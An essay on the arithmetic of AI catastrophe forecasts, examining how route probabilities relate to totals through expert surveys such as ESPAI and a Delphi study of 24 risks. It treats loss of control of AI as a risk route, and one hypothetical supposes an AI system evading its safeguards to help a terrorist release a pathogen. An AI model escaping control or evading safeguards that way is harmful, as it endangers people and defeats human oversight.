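# Do AI risk estimates add up? Probabilities for single routes to catastrophe and for the total

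## How route probabilities and totals should fit together

Surveys and forecasting tournaments ask people to estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction or something close to it. Some questions are about AI in general. Others are about a single route to catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI systems, someone using AI to build a weapon, or AI pushing states into a war. Answers to the two kinds of question are not always consistent.

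*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) contains a good example from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI venues. One set of 1,321 respondents gave the probability of "future AI advances" causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer (the middle one when ordered by size) was 5%. A different set of 661 respondents gave a median of 10% for the same outcome coming from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

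That looks the wrong way round, because losing control of AI is only one way for AI to bring about extinction. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science that a panel of experts wrote for governments, general-purpose AI could have catastrophic consequences without any loss of control, for example through malicious use. The loss-of-control question therefore covers only some of the futures that the general question covers, so its probability should not be higher.

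No respondent saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The second group may by chance have included more worried people. Respondents may have understood the questions differently than the researchers intended, and some may have judged badly. Group medians can also be inconsistent with each other even when every person's answers are consistent. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what consistent answers would look like, which is not as simple as the parts summing to the whole.

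### What the rules of probability require

A *route* here means one way an AI catastrophe could happen, such as loss of control, deliberate misuse or AI-driven war. The *total* is the probability that the catastrophe happens by any route. *Elicitation* means getting people to state their beliefs as numbers, whether by survey, interview or tournament. A set of probabilities is *coherent* if they can all hold at once under the rules of probability.

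Bets are the standard way to show why coherence matters. Suppose one person held both of the ESPAI medians, 5% for extinction from AI and 10% for extinction from loss of control of AI, and suppose bets could be settled even after extinction. That person should be willing to pay 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if loss of control causes extinction, and to sell for 5 cents a ticket worth a dollar if AI causes extinction in any way. The two trades leave them 5 cents down. If loss of control causes extinction, the dollar they receive on the first ticket covers the dollar they owe on the second. If AI causes extinction in some other way, they owe a dollar and receive nothing. If AI doesn't cause extinction, neither ticket pays out. They therefore lose at least 5 cents whatever happens.

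Estimates can be coherent and still be badly wrong. Someone who gives 0% to every route and to the total is coherent, and so is someone who gives 99% to all of them. If a set of estimates is incoherent, at least one must be wrong, unless the estimates are about different things than they seem to be.

The comparison also requires both estimates to use the same severity, deadline and background conditions. For example, we can't use the probability that one route causes a million deaths by 2030 to check whether a total for extinction by 2100 is coherent.

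Two main rules apply when the estimates answer matching questions. Under the simpler one, the *subset rule*, an event is at least as probable as any narrower event it includes. Catastrophe by a particular route is a narrower event than catastrophe by any route, so the total probability can't be lower than the probability of the most likely route. This holds even if the routes overlap or some haven't been identified.

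The other rule needs a complete list, so that every possible catastrophe comes by at least one of the listed routes. The total probability is then at most the sum of the routes' probabilities, because the sum counts a catastrophe more than once if it comes by more than one route. The two are equal only when the routes are *mutually exclusive*, meaning that at most one of them can happen.

If a complete list has three routes, with probabilities of 10%, 10% and 5%, the total can be anything from 10% to 25%. It is 25% if no catastrophe involves more than one route. It is 10% if the first two routes always occur together and the third never occurs without them. If the probabilities are 40%, 40% and 30%, the total can be anything from 40% to 100%.

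If the list is incomplete, the upper limit disappears as well, because some route that nobody listed might add any amount.

| | Routes may overlap | Routes mutually exclusive |
|---|---|---|
| List complete | Total lies between the largest route and the sum | Total equals the sum |
| List incomplete | Total is at least the largest route | Total is at least the sum |

Most real questionnaires belong in the bottom left cell, because they list a few overlapping routes and nobody has shown the list to be complete. Answers to these questionnaires are inconsistent only if the total is lower than the probability of the largest single route. The sum of the route probabilities can be higher or lower than the total without any inconsistency.

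A comment under the Effective Altruism Forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* applies this to Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from its users. The site had separate questions on global catastrophes from different sources, and one on a global catastrophe from any source. The commenter pointed out that several could happen by 2100, such as a nuclear one in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060. So even if the separate figures summed exactly to the overall figure, forecasters might still have given some chance to other sources, because overlap could have inflated the sum by as much as omitting those sources reduced it. The commenter allowed that a match would be weak evidence that they gave none, since an overall figure twice the sum would suggest that forecasters were very worried about something not on the list.

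People still often treat the probabilities of single routes as shares that simply add up to the total. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper that weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction, attributes to AI about 3 of the 5 percentage points that Metaculus forecasters give to human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, and about 10 of the 16.7 that the philosopher Toby Ord gives to it. Dividing the total this way is reasonable for extinction, since humanity can go extinct only once, but it depends on a particular understanding of what it means for AI to be the cause.

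### Three readings of a route question

"The probability that route X causes the catastrophe" sounds like the name of one event. It can name at least three.

A government could hand its air defences to an AI system that then stops obeying its operators, and a nuclear war could follow. If a survey has one line for loss of control and another for AI-driven war, this scenario could fit under either.

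On one reading, a route's probability includes every future in which that route contributes to catastrophe at all. A future in which both loss of control and war contribute therefore counts toward both probabilities. The route probabilities can then sum to more than the total, but if the list of routes is complete, they cannot sum to less.

On another reading, each catastrophe has a single *credited cause*. If one involves both a loss of control and a war, the respondent has to decide which to credit and count it only there. Statisticians who study mortality call the resulting figure the *crude probability*, the chance that a given cause is the one that kills when all the other causes are also operating. Crude probabilities do sum to the total, as long as the list covers every cause, including an "other" category.

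On the third reading, a route's probability is the chance that it would cause the catastrophe *on its own*. For AI-driven war, this is the chance that war would cause the catastrophe in a world where loss of control and misuse could not. This is the *net probability*, and net probabilities do not in general sum to the total. Cronin and Feuer (2000), in *Cumulative cause-specific mortality for cancer patients in the presence of other causes*, draw the same contrast for causes of death. The crude figures partition the deaths that actually occur, but the net figures do not sum to those deaths.

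Birnbaum's *On the Mathematics of Competing Risks* (1979) traces the distinction between crude and net probabilities to Daniel Bernoulli, who asked in the 18th century how a country's life table would change if smallpox disappeared. Bernoulli followed 1,300 newborn children. By age 20, 702 of them had died, about 96 from smallpox and 606 from other causes. The crude probabilities of death were therefore 7% from smallpox and 47% from other causes, which sum to the total of 54%.

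By Bernoulli's calculation, only about 80 more people would be alive at 20 if smallpox were removed. The gain is smaller than 96 because some of the children who would have died of smallpox die of something else before they reach 20. Deaths from other causes therefore rise to about 622, which makes their net probability 48%. If the two dangers are independent, the same table gives a net probability of about 12% for smallpox as the only danger. The net figures sum to about 60%, which is higher than the true total of 54% even though there is no error in the calculation.

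A crude probability can therefore change without any change in the danger it describes. *Monitoring Temporal Trends in Cancer Survival* gives the example of a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old with exactly the same mortality rate from cancer. The 80-year-old has the lower crude probability of dying of it, because something else is more likely to kill them first. Similarly, someone who becomes more worried about an AI-driven war in the 2030s should lower their crude probability of extinction through loss of control in the 2060s, even if they have learned nothing new about controlling AI. Their net probability for loss of control should stay the same.

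Birnbaum gives inequalities, due to Arthur Peterson, that limit how far apart the readings can be, however the causes depend on one another. Restated as probabilities of death, they put each net figure between the crude figure for that cause and the total. The "contributes at all" figure lies in the same range, because a cause credited with a catastrophe always contributes to it, and a cause can contribute only if a catastrophe happens. With five routes, the answers on either the net or the "contributes at all" reading could therefore sum to anything from the total to five times the total.

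An analyst also cannot convert one reading into another from the figures alone. Birnbaum shows that the same crude figures can arise from different kinds of dependence between the causes. Deriving net figures from crude ones therefore requires an added assumption, such as independence, or a specific model of how the causes are linked. A researcher studying causes of death might at least look for evidence of how they are linked, but there are no past AI catastrophes to examine.

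The net reading also assumes that deleting the other routes would leave this one unchanged, which is a bigger problem for AI than for smallpox. Some catastrophes may need two routes together, such as a terrorist who wants to release a pathogen and an AI system that evades its safeguards. Neither route would then cause a catastrophe alone, and the net figures could sum to less than the total. One route may also reduce the risk from another. If companies keep their strongest models locked up because they fear misuse, then deleting misuse might raise the chance of losing control, and the net figure for loss of control could even exceed the actual total. The inequalities above and the arithmetic below ignore such interactions.

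Actual questions vary in how clearly they specify a reading. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, 468 forecasters gave a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be "due to" an AI failure. This is close to the credited-cause reading, but the figure is conditional on a catastrophe, so getting a crude probability means multiplying it by the chance of a catastrophe. Someone who put that chance at 20% would have a crude probability of 5%.

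Other wordings don't settle whether the same extinction can count under more than one route. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked about extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other sources. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says the questions asked how likely each domain was to "be responsible for" extinction. If a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen that caused extinction, a forecaster could reasonably hold both AI and the pathogen responsible. The ESPAI verb, "causing", is no stricter.

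### How much of a gap overlap can explain

People can always cite overlap to excuse route probabilities that sum to more than the total, so we need to know how large an excess it can explain. This is easiest to calculate when the routes are independent, meaning that learning about one doesn't change the probability of the others.

Cronin and Feuer use the formula h₁ + h₂ − h₁h₂ for the total probability from two independent causes, where h₁ and h₂ are the net probabilities over some period. The last term is the chance that both causes would have struck within the period, which the plain sum counts twice. If two independent routes each have a probability of 40%, the sum is 80%, the overlap is 16% and the total is 64%.

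To get crude figures, one has to decide how to divide that 16% between the causes. Cronin and Feuer give half to each, assuming that each is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the period and so comes first in half of cases. The crude figures are then 32% each and sum to 64%, as they should.

With three or more independent routes, it is simpler to multiply the chances of escaping each one. Net probabilities of 10%, 10% and 5% give a chance of 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 77%, of escaping all three, so the total is 23%, while the sum is 25%. Net probabilities of 40%, 40% and 30% give a chance of 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.70, or about 25%, so the total is 75%, while the sum is 110%. The table also gives the crude figures, on the same even-timing assumption.

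| | Smaller risks, net | Smaller risks, crude | Larger risks, net | Larger risks, crude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10% | 9.3% | 40% | 27.6% |
| Route B | 10% | 9.3% | 40% | 27.6% |
| Route C | 5% | 4.5% | 30% | 19.6% |
| Sum of routes | 25% | 23.1% | 110% | 74.8% |
| Total | 23.1% | 23.1% | 74.8% | 74.8% |

A sum of 110% looks absurd at first sight, and yet the person who gave those three numbers may have been entirely coherent. For the larger risks it matters a great deal which reading a respondent had in mind. For the smaller ones it hardly matters at all. (Neither column, incidentally, shows what one would gain by eliminating a route. Getting rid of route A in the larger case brings the total down from 75% to 58%. That is 17 points, less than A's crude probability and well under half its net probability.)

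The pattern in the table is general. If the probabilities of independent routes sum to s, their total probability is at least 1 − e^(−s), however many routes there are and however the sum is divided among them. The total must be at least 9.5% for a sum of 10%, 22% for a sum of 25%, 39% for 50%, and 63% for 100%. Many published medians for AI catastrophe are 10% or lower, and in that range overlap between independent routes makes the total at most about half a percentage point lower than the sum. If someone's routes sum to 20% and their total is 10%, such overlap cannot explain the difference, because independent routes would give a total of at least 18%.

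The sum of the route probabilities can exceed the total by much more when the routes are dependent. Several routes might share a cause, such as a race between companies or states that makes loss of control, misuse and war all more likely at once. On the "contributes at all" reading, the sum divided by the total equals the average number of listed routes at work in a catastrophe. If the routes sum to 20% and the total is 10%, a catastrophe involves two of them on average, and one can ask whether the respondent believes that. An average of two might be quite plausible, but an average of six on a list of seven routes would be hard to take seriously.

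Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give a case where overlap must be large. They asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, and defined a catastrophic outcome as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming business as usual until 2030, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, and the other six at least 5%. The 24 figures therefore sum to at least 210%, so the risks can't be mutually exclusive parts of one total, and Saeri and colleagues did not intend them to be. For example, an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under two of their headings, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". They also warn that the outcomes are probably correlated and that they did not assess the chance of at least one catastrophe, so there is no total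 to compare with the sum.

### What happens to the rules in a group

Published figures are nearly always summaries of many people's estimates, most often medians. The medians for single routes do not generally add up to the median for the total, even when each person's own estimates do add up.

Suppose there are only two possible routes to catastrophe, they are mutually exclusive, and three people each give a probability for both. Each person's estimates are coherent, so their total is the sum of their two probabilities.

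| | Route A | Route B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Second person | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Third person | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 6.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The route medians sum to 20%, twice the median total. Each member's estimates were consistent, but a reader who saw only the medians would conclude that the group had contradicted itself.

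The discrepancy can also go the other way. If the second person's answers were 0% and 0% instead, both route medians would be 0% and the median total would be 10%. This gap would come from taking medians across people, not from a third route that the group had in mind and the questionnaire left out.

This happens because people disagree about which route is dangerous. If they ranked in the same order from least to most pessimistic on every route, the same person would give the median answer each time, and the medians for mutually exclusive routes would add up exactly. Real groups presumably fall somewhere between these cases. To check whether people's estimates add up, a researcher needs the individual answers, not just the published medians, to compare the sum of each person's route probabilities with that person's total.

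Unlike medians, means preserve sums. The mean of everyone's sum is the sum of the means, so if everyone's answers are coherent for mutually exclusive routes, the means are coherent too. In the table, 6.7% and 6.7% add up to 13.3%, allowing for rounding. If the routes overlap but the list is complete, coherent answers still give a mean total between the largest route mean and the sum of the route means. However, a few very high answers can pull a mean far from what most people think. On the general ESPAI question, the mean was 16.2% and the median 5%. Geometric means reduce the effect of such extremes, but they don't generally add up. If one person answers 1% and 9% for two mutually exclusive routes and another answers 9% and 1%, both have a total of 10%, but the geometric mean for each route is 3%, which gives a sum of only 6%.

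These rules require the same people to answer every question. If researchers instead assign questions to different people at random, each group's mean estimates the mean of the same population, so the rules should still hold apart from sampling error. But in the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated the likelihood of only the risks in which they had expertise, so specialists in cyberattacks, for example, supplied the figure for cyberattacks. People may well choose to study what worries them. If so, every figure would be higher than the whole panel would have given, and a bigger sample would not correct this.

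The subset rule is more robust because it also holds for medians. If everybody gives the narrower event no higher a probability than the broader one, then for any threshold, at least as many people give an answer above it for the broader event as for the narrower. The median for the broader event must therefore be at least as high. The same argument applies to the mean, the upper quartile and every other percentile. The rule also holds after rounding, as long as people round both answers in the same way, because rounding can turn a small difference into a tie but cannot reverse it.

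Rounding alone can still stop consistent probabilities from adding up. Someone who believes two mutually exclusive routes have probabilities of 3% and 4%, for a total of 7%, will report 5% for each route and 5% for the total if they round to the nearest 5%. The reported routes then sum to 10%, twice the reported total.

So when only group medians are available, a higher median for a narrow event than for a broad one that includes it is much stronger evidence of a real inconsistency than a sum that exceeds a total. The opening example is this stronger kind of evidence. Another pair of ESPAI questions follows the rule. A further 655 respondents answered the general question with the words "within the next 100 years" added, which makes the event narrower. Their median was the same as for the general question, 5%, and their mean was a little lower, at 14.4%.

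Rounding and sampling error can still exaggerate the difference between two medians. Answers to questions like these tend to cluster at round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a median near the boundary between two clusters can shift from one to the other when a few people change their answers. On the loss-of-control question, 51.4% of respondents (about 340 of 661) gave 10% or more. If ten of them had given 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%. On the general question, under half gave 10% or more, and the median fell in the lower cluster. A modest difference in opinion can therefore double the median.

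The mean answers were 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for AI in general, a gap of 3.2 points. Given how widely the answers varied and how many people gave them, the standard error of that gap (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce) is about 1.2 points. Chance alone would produce a gap 2.7 times the standard error less than one time in a hundred. So the difference between the groups is probably real, though the gap between their means is smaller than the gap between their medians.

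### Names for the errors

If overlap, medians, rounding and chance don't fully explain a mismatch between the route probabilities and the total, respondents may have taken the question to be about a different event than the researchers intended, or they may have made an error of judgement. Psychologists have named the most relevant errors and studied them in experiments unrelated to AI.

*Subadditivity* is the tendency to give the parts of an event probabilities that sum to more than the probability given to the whole. This is an error when the parts are mutually exclusive but may be correct when they overlap, so a sum above the total is not necessarily a sign of bias.

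The *conjunction fallacy* is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. This breaks the subset rule: "AI causes extinction and loss of control is how it happens" is a narrower event than "AI causes extinction", so it cannot be more probable. If ESPAI respondents understood the two questions as worded, an error of this kind is a natural explanation for the 5% and the 10%.

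A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by wording or answer format that should make no difference. It usually shows up between groups who got different versions of the same question, so each person's answers can still follow both rules. Grace and colleagues found a large framing effect in the same survey, on when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave some respondents fixed dates and asked for the probability of this by each date, and gave others fixed probabilities and asked for the matching dates. The date with a 50% chance was 34 years away based on the first group's answers and 17 years away based on the second group's.

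## Surveys of AI researchers: a narrower risk rated higher than a broader one

The ESPAI medians of 5% for extinction from AI in general and 10% for extinction from loss of control come from the 2023 round of the survey. The 2022 medians were the same. AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical since the first round in 2016, so readers can compare rounds to see which oddities persist.

### Who answered, and what they saw

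For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 people who had published in any of six leading AI venues during 2022. They offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague about the topic, so that it would not mainly attract people who worry about AI. They received responses from 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working addresses. The 2022 round drew on only two of the six venues and had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17%.

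Each person then received a random selection of the questions. Nearly everyone answered one about the overall impact of human-level AI, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as one of the possible outcomes. At the end of the 2023 survey, each person also received one of three questions explicitly about extinction. The 2022 survey had only two such questions, and most respondents saw neither.

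If people who fear AI were more likely to take part, all the figures would be too high. But because respondents were randomly assigned to versions of a question, this bias would affect each version about equally. It could not by itself produce a higher estimate for a narrower event than for a broader one.

### The three extinction questions

All three questions asked for the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed only in the cause they named, except that the question added in 2023 also set a 100-year limit.

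| Cause of extinction | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 points |
| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 points |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

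In both years, the mean and median answers for loss of control break the subset rule, while those for the next 100 years follow it. The largest gap in the 2023 results is 5 points, between the mean for loss of control and the mean for the next 100 years. This gap doesn't break the rule because neither event contains the other. For example, AI could escape human control in 150 years, which is outside the 100-year period.

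### Could it be chance?

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, noticed the problem as soon as the 2022 results came in. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace 2022), she called the higher figure for loss of control weird. She suggested that it arose because different people had answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

The second half of this explanation is clearly right. In 2023, the share of respondents answering 10% or more was 47% for the general question and 51% for loss of control, just either side of half. The difference between the medians therefore doesn't show that researchers consider loss of control twice as likely as extinction from AI in general.

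The means are a better test of whether there is a real difference, and in 2023 they were 2.7 standard errors apart. The standard error of such a gap comes from squaring each standard deviation, dividing it by the number of respondents, adding the two results and taking the square root. For 2022, which had far fewer respondents, the sum is 3.28 + 4.24 = 7.52, which gives a standard error of about 2.7 points. The means were 4.8 points apart that year, or 1.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve.

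The 2022 result on its own is therefore weak. It is also the kind of result people pick out after the fact, because it looks odd, and among dozens of survey questions something will usually look odd. The 2023 result isn't open to that objection. By then the question was already on the table, and a much larger sample gave the same answer. (The calculation is also generous to chance. It measures the gap from zero, while the subset rule allows loss of control to be lower than the total, and it would be lower if researchers saw any real danger from other routes.)

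The answers are also out of order at the 75th percentile. Grace and colleagues report the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It was 19 points for the general question and 29 points for loss of control, in both years. Since the 25th percentile can't be below zero or above the median, the 75th must have been between 19% and 24% for the general question, and between 29% and 39% for loss of control. Under the subset rule, the figure for loss of control should be no higher than the general one, but it is at least 5 points higher. Some of that difference could again be a jump between round numbers, this time from 20% to 30%.

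So Grace's explanation accounts for most of the size of the gap between the medians, but probably not for its direction.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and the results would help here, but no published results have turned up. Grace wrote in July 2025 that they should be out soon, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), a forum thread started by the user AlexChalk. They were still listed as coming soon in June 2026.

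### Misreading or misjudgement?

If the difference is real, the two groups either understood the questions differently than AI Impacts intended or judged badly. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the loss-of-control event as "necessarily less probable" than the general one. Besides noise, it suggests the representativeness heuristic as an explanation, which is the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a typical picture. A question that mentions people losing control of their machines might call to mind the standard story of how AI would end humanity, while "future AI advances" doesn't call to mind any particular story. Rating the narrower event higher for this reason would be an instance of the conjunction fallacy.

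Some respondents may have misread the loss-of-control question as conditional, and answered how likely extinction would be *if* humans proved unable to control AI. Someone who gives loss of control a 50% chance, and extinction a 20% chance if control is lost, should answer 10% to the question as intended. If they read it as conditional, they would answer 20%, which could easily be higher than their figure for extinction from AI in general.

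Other respondents may have read the two phrases as competing causes. A researcher who expects the technology to be sound but people to mishandle it might attribute an extinction to human inability rather than to AI advances. On that reading, the second event isn't contained in the first, and either could be more probable.

We can't tell these explanations apart from the figures, but we might be able to by listening to people as they answer. AI Impacts did this when developing its questions, by having test respondents think aloud about what each question meant.

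### The question nearly everyone answered

The question about overall impact has a different form. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity. In 2022, 559 people answered, and in 2023, 2,704 did. The table draws on the 2022 results and on AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

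| Outcome | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 24% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Sum | 60% | 99% | 75% | 100% |

The bottom row shows with real data how medians can fail to add up even when nobody has made a mistake. Every respondent had to make the five figures total 100%. The means also total 100%, apart from rounding, but the medians fall 25 points short in 2023 and 40 points short in 2022.

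The median answer is 5% for both the "extremely bad" line and the general extinction question, but in 2023 the mean was only 9% for "extremely bad", against 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. One would expect the "extremely bad" figure to be at least as high as the other, because extinction is surely extremely bad, the category also includes other disasters, and respondents were told to assume that very powerful AI would arrive. Sampling error does not explain the gap of 7 points, which is about eight times the standard error even if the mean for "extremely bad" is as uncertain as the other.

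This comparison is more revealing than the one between the extinction questions because the same people answered both questions. AI Impacts assigned the extinction questions at random, so the 1,321 people who got the general one should have averaged about 9% for "extremely bad", like everyone else. Their average for extinction was about 7 points higher, so some of them must have given extinction a higher probability than "extremely bad". One person's two answers can differ by at most 100 points, so at least 7% of the group must have done this. If the typical excess among those who did was 20 points, they made up more than a third of the group.

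They did not necessarily contradict themselves. The extinction question also covers severe disempowerment, and a respondent might regard a world run by machines as only "on balance bad", or even as fine. The average probability given to "on balance bad" was another 18%, which is large enough to include such cases. Conversely, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace says it is unclear what respondents have in mind when they predict extremely bad outcomes, and that some of their written comments mention risks other than extinction.

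A second possible explanation is that AI might wipe out humanity before it reaches human level. The extinction question includes such futures, but the other question excludes them because it assumes that human-level AI arrives. They would have to account for a large part of the danger, though. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 90% chance of ever existing, and extinction a 9% chance if it does. Futures with human-level AI then contribute about 8 percentage points to their probability of extinction. To reach 16%, they would need another 8 points from the 10% of futures without human-level AI, so AI would have to destroy or disempower humanity in four out of five of those.

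The number of outcomes a question lists may also affect the answers. When people are unsure, they tend to give answers closer to an equal share for each outcome, which psychologists call partition dependence. With five outcomes, an equal share is 20%. A question about extinction alone has two outcomes, either it happens or it doesn't, so an equal share is 50%. That would make the extinction answers higher even with no difference in what people believe.

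None of the three explanations fits the 2022 results well. The mean that year was 14% for "extremely bad" and 15.7% for extinction, a gap of under 2 points, which could easily be chance. From 2022 to 2023 the extinction figure hardly changed, while the figure for "extremely bad" fell by about a third. Yet the meaning of disempowerment, the assumption about human-level AI and the number of categories were the same in both years. The 2022 sample was small enough that a true gap of perhaps 5 points could have gone undetected, so these explanations may still account for part of the 2023 gap. But something else seems to have changed too. One possibility is the order and flow of the questions, which AI Impacts altered in 2023. It also recruited from more venues, but this is a less likely cause because respondents from the two original venues had similar opinions to the full sample.

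Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so anyone could check how many people gave extinction a higher figure than all extremely bad outcomes, and by how much. The data would also allow a better test of Grace's explanation for the 5% and the 10%. If the people who got the loss-of-control question happened to be more worried, their answers for "extremely bad" should be higher too. If their "extremely bad" answers match everyone else's, the wording is probably responsible.

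Nobody appears to have published either comparison, although others have used the data. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the answers about timing. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared the researchers' answers to the general extinction question with those of 241 language models. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%, so the typical figures don't show how widely the researchers disagreed. Kauk did not examine whether each researcher's answers were consistent with one another.

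### The timing questions

The framing effect in the survey's timing questions has also persisted. In 2023, respondents who were given dates and asked for probabilities (the *fixed-years* version) put a 50% chance of human-level AI twice as far away as those who were given probabilities and asked for dates (the *fixed-probabilities* version). In 2022 the figures were 46 and 29 years. Each person got the same version throughout, so the difference is between random halves of the sample and does not show that individuals contradicted themselves. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, and give them equal weight.

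Two descriptions of the milestone itself produced a bigger gap. In 2023, some respondents estimated when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Others estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it seems that machines able to do every task could also do every occupation. If so, the subset rule applies here too, and "every task by 2047" can't be more probable than "every occupation by 2047".

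The gap has exceeded 60 years in every round since 2016. As with loss of control, there are possible explanations. Only the version about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The version about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and also asked respondents to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have made them more cautious.

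Some respondents also contradicted themselves, but the researchers removed these contradictions from the headline results. In 2023, 206 of 2,752 respondents gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the timeframe grew longer, such as a higher chance that AI would manage a task within 10 years than within 20. These answers break the subset rule, and differences in group or wording can't explain them.

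Even so, many of these people may have misread the question. The researchers also removed 67 respondents' sets of probabilities that summed to exactly 100%, because the same people had given falling probabilities elsewhere. They had apparently divided 100% among the dates, but the probability for each later date should include the probability for the earlier ones. About 7% of respondents gave at least one impossible answer, on questions much simpler than those about extinction.

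### Are the extinction figures robust?

Grace argues in the *FAQ* that the main finding still holds despite all this. Across the rounds and question versions, the median for extinction or something similarly bad has always been at least 5%. People who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of very advanced AI gave the same median as everyone else, so the result can't be due to committed worriers. Grace also doubts that respondents write 5% when they mean a tiny fraction of a percent. That concern comes from an experiment in which members of the public gave far lower figures when answering in the form "1 in X".

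Several AI researchers criticized the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought they encouraged the idea that AI is an existential threat, and objected that some required respondents to assume human-level AI would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism.

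The results don't support these two objections very well, at least as explanations for high numbers. In 2023, the question that assumes human-level AI produced the lowest mean of the four, at 9%, while the extinction questions, which don't assume it, produced higher means. The only version that names a mechanism, though a vague one, also got higher answers than the version that names none. A more detailed scenario might have a different effect.

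The critics have a stronger case when they say that wording matters. In 2023 the means ranged from 9% to 19.4% for outcomes that many readers would treat as interchangeable. Grace and colleagues report that when different researchers asked a similar population a reworded version of the outcome question in 2019, the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. The ESPAI median on that question has been 5% every time. Similar answers to several questions from one team, all of which mention human extinction, can't show what a differently designed questionnaire would find.

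Grace's case for "at least 5%" also relies on the subset rule. If people give 5% to extinction from AI within 100 years, or through loss of control, they should give at least 5% to extinction from AI at any time and by any route. So 5% is a safe lower bound for the total, because the median answer to every version of the question was at least 5%. But the loss-of-control question alone would give a lower bound of 10%, and people asked directly for the total gave a median of 5%.

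## Expert surveys that ask about several routes at once

The extinction questions in ESPAI name at most one route, loss of control. Other surveys have given experts a list of routes, but the largest of them did not ask for a total, so it cannot show whether people's route probabilities fit their totals.

### Twenty-four risks without a total

That survey is the June 2026 study of 24 AI risks by Saeri and colleagues. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, based on the harm they expected over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual, and once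 assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

The table gives the panel's mean probability of a catastrophic outcome for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
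| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The 18 risks that the panel put at 10% or more under business as usual sum to at least 180%. If they were independent, the chance of escaping all of them would be at most 0.9^18, or 15%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. This lower bound rises to 93% with the exact figures for the five risks in the table and 5% for each of the six lowest risks. Even the figures for the scenario with mitigations would give about 80%.

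Saeri and colleagues do not make this calculation, and they warn against such conclusions in a footnote about correlated outcomes. But the 18 out of 24 is the first takeaway on the study's public page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and many readers will probably combine the figures in their heads.

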